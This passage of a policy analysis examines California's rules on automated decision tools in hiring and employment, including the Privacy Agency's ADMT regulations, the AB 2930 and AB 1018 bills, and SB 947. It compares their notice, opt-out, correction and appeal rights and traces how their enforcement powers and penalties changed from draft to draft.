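Californians' closest equivalent to these rights comes from regulations that the California Privacy Protection Agency was already drafting in 2024. Its board adopted them on July 24, 2025, and they took effect on January 1, 2026, according to the agency's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology (ADMT)*. Businesses have until January 1, 2027 to comply with the part on automated decisions, according to the agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

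The California Privacy Protection Agency narrowed its own rules during drafting. Its *Draft Text of Regulations* (October 2024) covered technology whose output was "a key factor" in a person's decision. The final rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. Under the definition quoted in Inside Privacy's *Navigating California's New and Emerging AI Employment Regulations*, technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a decision "without human involvement". A person counts as involved only if they know how to interpret the output, review it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

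AB 2930 had a broad test for when notice was required and a narrow one for when people could opt out. The agency's rules use a single narrow test for both, though that test is harder to evade by having a person approve decisions without really reviewing them.

| How the employer decides | Notice under AB 2930 | Opt-out under AB 2930 | Agency's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scorer rejects people automatically | Yes | Yes, if feasible | Apply |
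| A recruiter sees only the top scores | Yes | Unclear | Probably apply to those whom the recruiter never sees |
| A recruiter approves every score without thinking | Yes | Probably not | Apply |
| A recruiter reads and weighs every file | Yes | No | Do not apply |

Where the rules apply, the notice resembles AB 2930's. According to the law firm Littler, an employer must explain what the tool is for, how it makes the decision, which categories of personal information affect its output, and how the employer will use that output. The employer must also tell people about their rights to opt out and to get information about the tool. The rules give people the right to request details of how a business used the technology to make a decision about them, whereas AB 2930 would have required the employer to provide an explanation without being asked.

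The opt-out has large exceptions. A business can refuse it if people can appeal to a human instead. California Privacy Protection Agency slides on the draft rules specified a "qualified human decisionmaker" for such appeals. The slides also described an exception for hiring, available to a business that had evaluated its tool and adopted safeguards to ensure that it worked as intended and did not discriminate. According to the National Law Review, the final rules also have a hiring exception, which depends on the tool working properly and not discriminating unlawfully. An applicant whom the scorer rejects automatically would have had the clearest right to opt out under AB 2930, but may have none under the rules, and has no easy way to check whether the employer qualifies for the exception.

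The rules also apply to fewer organizations. They cover businesses subject to the state's consumer privacy law, which in 2024 meant those that had at least $25 million in yearly revenue, handled the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers, or earned half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. AB 2930 would also have covered nonprofits, local government and ten-person businesses. The privacy law already lets people correct personal information that the businesses it covers hold about them, but, like AB 2930, it doesn't entitle a rejected applicant to a new decision.

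Workers facing dismissal or discipline have a separate protection in SB 947, which Newsom signed on September 30, 2026, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). An employer that relied primarily on an automated system must tell the worker so in writing, describe the data the system used and name someone who can explain the decision, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting.

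### "Adverse outcomes" in AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's next bill, AB 1018, would have given most of the information only to people who received an unfavorable decision. In the version of August 28, 2026, which CalMatters reproduces, a company still had to give a short notice before the decision, but it could do so on its website or in an automatic reply. It had to disclose more only after an "adverse outcome", meaning a decision that denied, ended or materially reduced someone's access to an opportunity or service. The term also covered materially worse terms than similar people received, if those terms were likely to limit, delay or effectively deny access.

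The company would then have had 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, and to explain how to request more information, such as the traits the tool measured and any parameters that had disproportionately affected the result. The Orange County Business Council called the new trigger a "meaningful narrowing". That is true for a lender that approves most of its applicants, but the change would have made little difference to an employer with one vacancy and 1,000 applicants, since it would turn down 999 of them.

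AB 1018 also dealt with the weakness in AB 2930's right to correct data. It required a deployer with more than 25 employees to let a person correct wrong information and appeal after an adverse outcome. If fixing the applicant's dates would have changed the result, the employer had to change its decision where feasible or explain why it couldn't. If she appealed with enough documentation, the employer had to review the appeal within 30 business days, reverse the decision if it found it incorrect, and give reasons for any refusal. But the employer would have judged the appeal itself, and the bill did not require a human reviewer.

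Amendments in 2025 removed the bill's own opt-out, and the last version left opting out to the Privacy Agency's rules.

These changes did not satisfy the California Chamber of Commerce. Its *Floor Alert* (2026), written to persuade senators to vote no, ranks the notices and the rights to correct and appeal as industry's second-biggest concern, behind the bill's coverage of tools that only assist a human decision. It lists costs such as changing computer systems, training staff and setting up an appeals process, but doesn't estimate them.

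Under an exception in the August text that could have covered the résumé scorer, a company owed no disclosure after an adverse outcome if its system had sorted résumés by "bona fide occupational qualifications". In discrimination law, the phrase means a trait, such as sex or age, that a particular job genuinely requires. Here it presumably meant any real job requirement, such as a nursing license, and it is unclear whether a general score from 0 to 100 would have qualified. If it did, the rejected applicant could still have corrected her dates and appealed, but the employer would not have had to tell her so, because that information was part of the disclosure.

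## Enforcement by the Civil Rights Department and public prosecutors

Only public officials could have enforced the rights to notice, explanation and correction. If an employer had sent a rejected applicant nothing, she could have complained to the Civil Rights Department, but AB 2930 would not have given her a right to sue over the omission.

### How the powers moved

AB 331, the 2023 bill, would have let individuals sue deployers and required companies to send every impact assessment to the Civil Rights Department within 60 days of completing it. Bauer-Kahan left both provisions out of AB 2930. As introduced, AB 2930 would have required companies to hand over an assessment only when the Department asked for it, and would have let only public prosecutors sue: the Attorney General, district attorneys, county counsel, city attorneys and, with the district attorney's consent, full-time city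 prosecutors.

At first, the bill let the Civil Rights Department collect assessments but not sue, and the prosecutors who could sue had no way to get them. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that it was unclear how prosecutors were meant to support a claim of discrimination. In April, Bauer-Kahan amended the bill to let the Department share assessments with prosecutors and bring its own lawsuits.

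The June 24 amendments gave the Privacy Agency the power to demand assessments and to fine companies that withheld them. They also extended the deadline for providing an assessment from 7 days to 30. The Department could still investigate and sue, but it now needed the Privacy Agency to request the assessments, which were the main evidence, and pass them on. The July text allowed the Privacy Agency to share assessments but didn't require it to.

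The California Legislature's August 15 version of the bill, which covered only employment, made the Department the only body that could sue. It also appears to have deleted the whole section on investigations, leaving nobody with an express power to demand an assessment. The August 28 text, which CalMatters reproduces, restored a shorter version of that section and gave the Department that power.

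| Version | Who may investigate | Who may demand an assessment | Who may fine a company for withholding it | Who may sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced (February) | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department, within 7 days | Civil Rights Department | Public prosecutors |
| April | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department, within 7 days | Civil Rights Department | Public prosecutors and Civil Rights Department |
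| July | Civil Rights Department | Privacy Agency, within 30 days | Privacy Agency | Public prosecutors and Civil Rights Department |
| August 28 | Civil Rights Department | Civil Rights Department, within 30 days | Nobody | Civil Rights Department |

### Fines for withholding an assessment

Under the July text, a company that failed to hand over an assessment on time would have faced a fine of up to $10,000 per violation. Each day it used the tool without having submitted the assessment would have counted as a separate violation. An employer that was 30 days late and used the résumé scorer every day could therefore have owed up to $300,000.

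The penalty for a company that had never done an assessment is less clear. The duty was to provide "any impact assessment that it performed", so a company that had performed none could argue that it had withheld nothing. Mahoney's July memo to the Privacy Agency's board, however, described the fines as a penalty for failing to complete the required assessments. If the literal reading is right, the bill would have punished withholding an assessment much more heavily than never doing one. Skipping the assessment would still have violated the bill, but a prosecutor could have sought a money penalty for it only if discrimination was involved.

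The August 28 text has no fine. An employer could have ignored the Department's request for 30 days, waited for a formal notice of violation, and then used the 45 days the bill allowed to correct the violation. If it handed over the assessment on the last day, at least 75 days after the request, it would have avoided a court order and probably any penalty. Under the July text, the same delay would have put it 45 days past the deadline and exposed it to fines of up to $450,000.

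### What a court could award

The bill's July text let a court issue an injunction ordering a company to do or stop doing something, or declare that the company had broken the law. The court could also award reasonable legal fees and costs. The text allowed a civil penalty of $25,000 per violation "only in an action for a violation involving algorithmic discrimination". Unlike the fine, this penalty was a fixed amount, so a judge who thought it too harsh for a minor case could have refused to award it but not reduced it.

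The bill did not define what counted as a single violation. In the résumé scorer example, 40 more women would have advanced if women had passed at the same rate as men. Suppose a court found that the scorer had unlawfully screened out 40 women. If using the scorer was one violation, the penalty would have been $25,000, a small sum for a large employer. If each woman counted separately, it would have been $1 million. The bill made each day of withholding an assessment a distinct violation but included no such rule for discrimination. A company could have argued that the legislature deliberately left one out. A prosecutor could have answered that "per violation" would mean little if a year of discrimination against hundreds of people counted as one violation.

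The word "involving" also makes the penalty's scope unclear. Suppose an employer's assessment identified a reasonable risk of discrimination and the employer used the scorer anyway, but a prosecutor stepped in before anyone applied. The employer would have broken the ban, but the scorer would not yet have contributed to any discrimination, so the penalty might not have applied. The prosecutor could then have stopped the tool but not punished the company. Conversely, an employer that used a discriminatory scorer and also failed to notify 1,000 applicants might have faced a separate penalty for each missing notice, on the theory that those violations involved discrimination too.

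A company whose tool did not discriminate would have faced, at worst, an injunction, a declaratory judgment and a bill for legal fees for breaking the bill's other rules, such as those requiring notices and explanations of decisions. The loss of AB 331's private right to sue matters most for these violations, because prosecutors with limited time would probably not have pursued a missing notice that carried no penalty. However, private lawsuits would have exposed companies to claims over small errors in a long list of disclosures, and the July text required far more of them than the February text.

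### Forty-five days to fix the problem

Before suing for an injunction, a prosecutor or the Department would have had to give the company 45 days' written notice of the alleged violation. If the company fixed the violation in that time and confirmed this in writing under penalty of perjury, the prosecutor or the Department could not have sought an injunction for that violation.

The notice requirement and the chance to cure violations applied only to injunctions. A prosecutor seeking the $25,000 penalty could have sued without waiting, and an employer that fixed its scoring tool could still have had to pay for past discrimination. The Assembly committee's summary described notice as a condition for any action, which would have protected companies much more than the bill's text did.

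According to the official digest at the top of the bill, a company had to swear that it had cured the violation and that there would be no further violations, but the operative section required only the first statement. A company could therefore have fixed its tool, sworn that it had done so, and later released an update with the same fault, which would presumably have started a new 45-day period.

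The bill made no exception for emergencies. An employer that screened all its applicants within a month could have finished hiring before a prosecutor was allowed to ask a court to stop it. The bill also did not define a cure. Adjusting the scorer would have helped future applicants, but it is unclear whether the employer would also have had to reconsider the 40 women it had already turned away.

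### Secrecy and candor

The bill's February text treated assessments as public records once the Department had them. Anyone could have requested a copy, and the Department would have removed only the trade secrets. Business trade associations wanted a full exemption from the Public Records Act, the state's freedom-of-information law. They argued that secrecy would encourage candor and keep assessments from becoming "fodder for litigation". The June amendments added this exemption, including for copies that the Privacy Agency shared with other public bodies.

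As with their other disclosures, companies could leave trade secrets out of the copy they gave the state, and the February text had already provided for redacting any they included. This weakens the justification given in the bill's findings, that the exemption was necessary to keep trade secrets in the assessments confidential.

The exemption from disclosure probably would have done little to make companies more candid. Publicity gives a company a reason to write as little as possible, but the ban on tools with an identified risk already did. The exemption would also have prevented researchers from comparing the assessments of rival products, and those comparisons might have helped the state decide which companies to investigate.

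The exemption would not have ended the companies' worries about litigation either, because a lawyer suing under another law could still have asked the company itself for the assessment. Under a different clause, though, giving an assessment to the state would not have waived any attorney-client privilege or other legal protection that already covered it.

Mahoney and her colleagues at the Privacy Agency wanted the legislature to narrow the exemption. The August 28 version of the bill kept it for assessments sent to the Civil Rights Department.

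### One enforcer or several

The trade associations also told the Assembly committee that having multiple enforcers would "invariably create confusion" and that the Attorney General alone should enforce the bill, so that companies across the state would face one consistent interpretation. Bauer-Kahan's April amendments instead added the Department as an enforcer. The committee's staff thought this would make the enforcement scheme more complete.

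The associations' objection was reasonable, because the bill didn't define "reasonable risk" or "mitigated". A district attorney in one county could have accepted an adjusted scoring tool that a city attorney in another would have sued over. Courts would eventually have settled such disagreements, but companies would have had to guess in the meantime. The main argument for several enforcers is that a single one could have left the law unenforced if it was short of staff or changed its priorities, and the people affected couldn't have sued.

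The July text gave nobody the power to make rules. Such rules could have settled the meaning of these terms for everyone while leaving several enforcers in place. Privacy Agency staff asked for optional rulemaking power over certain sections, but the trade associations would probably have resisted. In the same letter, they warned against agencies "over-regulating this technology" and against leaving such decisions to unelected officials. They also wanted the bill to override local rules, which it didn't do.

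In August the Civil Rights Department became the bill's only enforcer. The associations had wanted a single enforcer, but they had wanted it to be the Attorney General. The Department was a sensible choice for a bill about discrimination at work, since it already enforces the state's employment discrimination law.

### Staff, hearings and the Privacy Agency's wishes

Under the first versions of the bill, the Department would have had to hold administrative hearings, which resemble small trials, to impose fines. The Assembly committee's staff had heard that the Department lacked the people and money for this. They expected it to need new administrative law judges and new procedures for evidence and testimony.

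Moving the fines to the Privacy Agency would have avoided this problem, because that agency already had full administrative power to enforce the state's privacy law. This would explain the move, although the legislature's documents don't give it as the reason. The August 28 text, written after the Senate Appropriations Committee had cut the bill, is also consistent with this explanation, because it had no fines and so required no hearings.

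The Privacy Agency's staff were unhappy with the agency's role in the bill. Under the July text, the agency could fine a company for withholding an assessment, but if an assessment showed serious discrimination, the agency could only forward it to someone else. The staff recommended that the agency's board support the bill if it were amended to let the agency enforce all of it. They argued that businesses covered by both the bill and the agency's own draft regulations would face two overlapping sets of requirements, which could diverge further whenever the legislature amended the law.

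The overlap doesn't show that the Privacy Agency should have been in charge of a civil rights law. The staff also suggested a more direct way to deal with the duplication, which was to let an assessment done under one law count under the other if it met the same requirements. That would have saved companies from doing the work twice, whoever enforced the bill. The August amendments left out this suggestion and removed the agency from the bill altogether.

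### State agencies and exempt technology

The May 16 amendments set a separate timetable for state agencies. Each agency had to give the Privacy Agency a list of the tools it first used before 2025, with each tool's role in decisions and the population it affected. Much of this information should already have existed, because an earlier law, AB 302, required the state's Department of Technology to inventory high-risk systems by September 2024. An agency did not have to list a tool it adopted in March 2025, even though the later schedule was supposed to cover every tool.

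The Privacy Agency would then have had until January 1, 2027 to set a compliance date for each tool. Mahoney warned that this could be slow and complex and that her agency would certainly need more resources. A private landlord with an existing screening tool would have had to assess it by the end of 2025, while a state benefits office could have had until the final deadline of January 1, 2031.

It is hard to see how anyone would have enforced the schedule. The July text allowed the Privacy Agency to act against a state agency that missed its deadline, but only "as authorized" in two other sections. One let the Privacy Agency fine companies only for withholding assessments, and the other did not include it among those who could sue.

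The exemption for cybersecurity and fraud detection would have limited enforcement further, because exempt technology fell outside the whole bill, including its powers to investigate and demand assessments. The August 28 text kept the exemption unchanged, although Privacy Agency staff had asked for a narrower one. It could have mattered even in a bill confined to employment. For example, a store might fire cashiers whom its software flagged for suspected theft. That software looks exempt, like the system that flags benefits claims, so the store could have argued that it owed nobody a notice or an assessment.

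### The rules for employment today

In April, Bauer-Kahan added the clause preserving other legal remedies, so an applicant could still have sued under the Fair Employment and Housing Act, which lets individuals go to court after filing a complaint with the Department. The August 28 text also protected workers' rights under employment contracts and union agreements.

California has since adapted that law to software without a new statute. The Civil Rights Council, the Department's rulemaking body, issued regulations on automated decision systems in employment that took effect on October 1, 2025. They confirm that an employer breaks the existing law if it uses such a system to discriminate, and they require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make evidence of whether an employer tested for bias, how well it tested, and how it responded to the results relevant to a discrimination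 claim or defense, but they don't require an impact assessment. This gives careful employers some of the legal protection that AB 2930 would not have given them.

Labor unions wanted more than this. Governor Newsom vetoed their first attempt, Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, on October 13, 2025, objecting that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. In 2026 he signed SB 947, a narrower successor sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026).

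The argument over who should enforce such rules continued with SB 7 and SB 947. An early version of SB 7, described in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 7* (2025), would have let workers, their unions, the state Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors sue. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), a staff analysis from June, lists only the Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors as enforcers. It lists a penalty of $500 per violation, a fiftieth of AB 2930's, along with damages, including punitive damages, which AB 2930 did not offer. Because SB 947 doesn't cover hiring, a woman rejected by a résumé scorer would still have to bring her discrimination claim under the older law.
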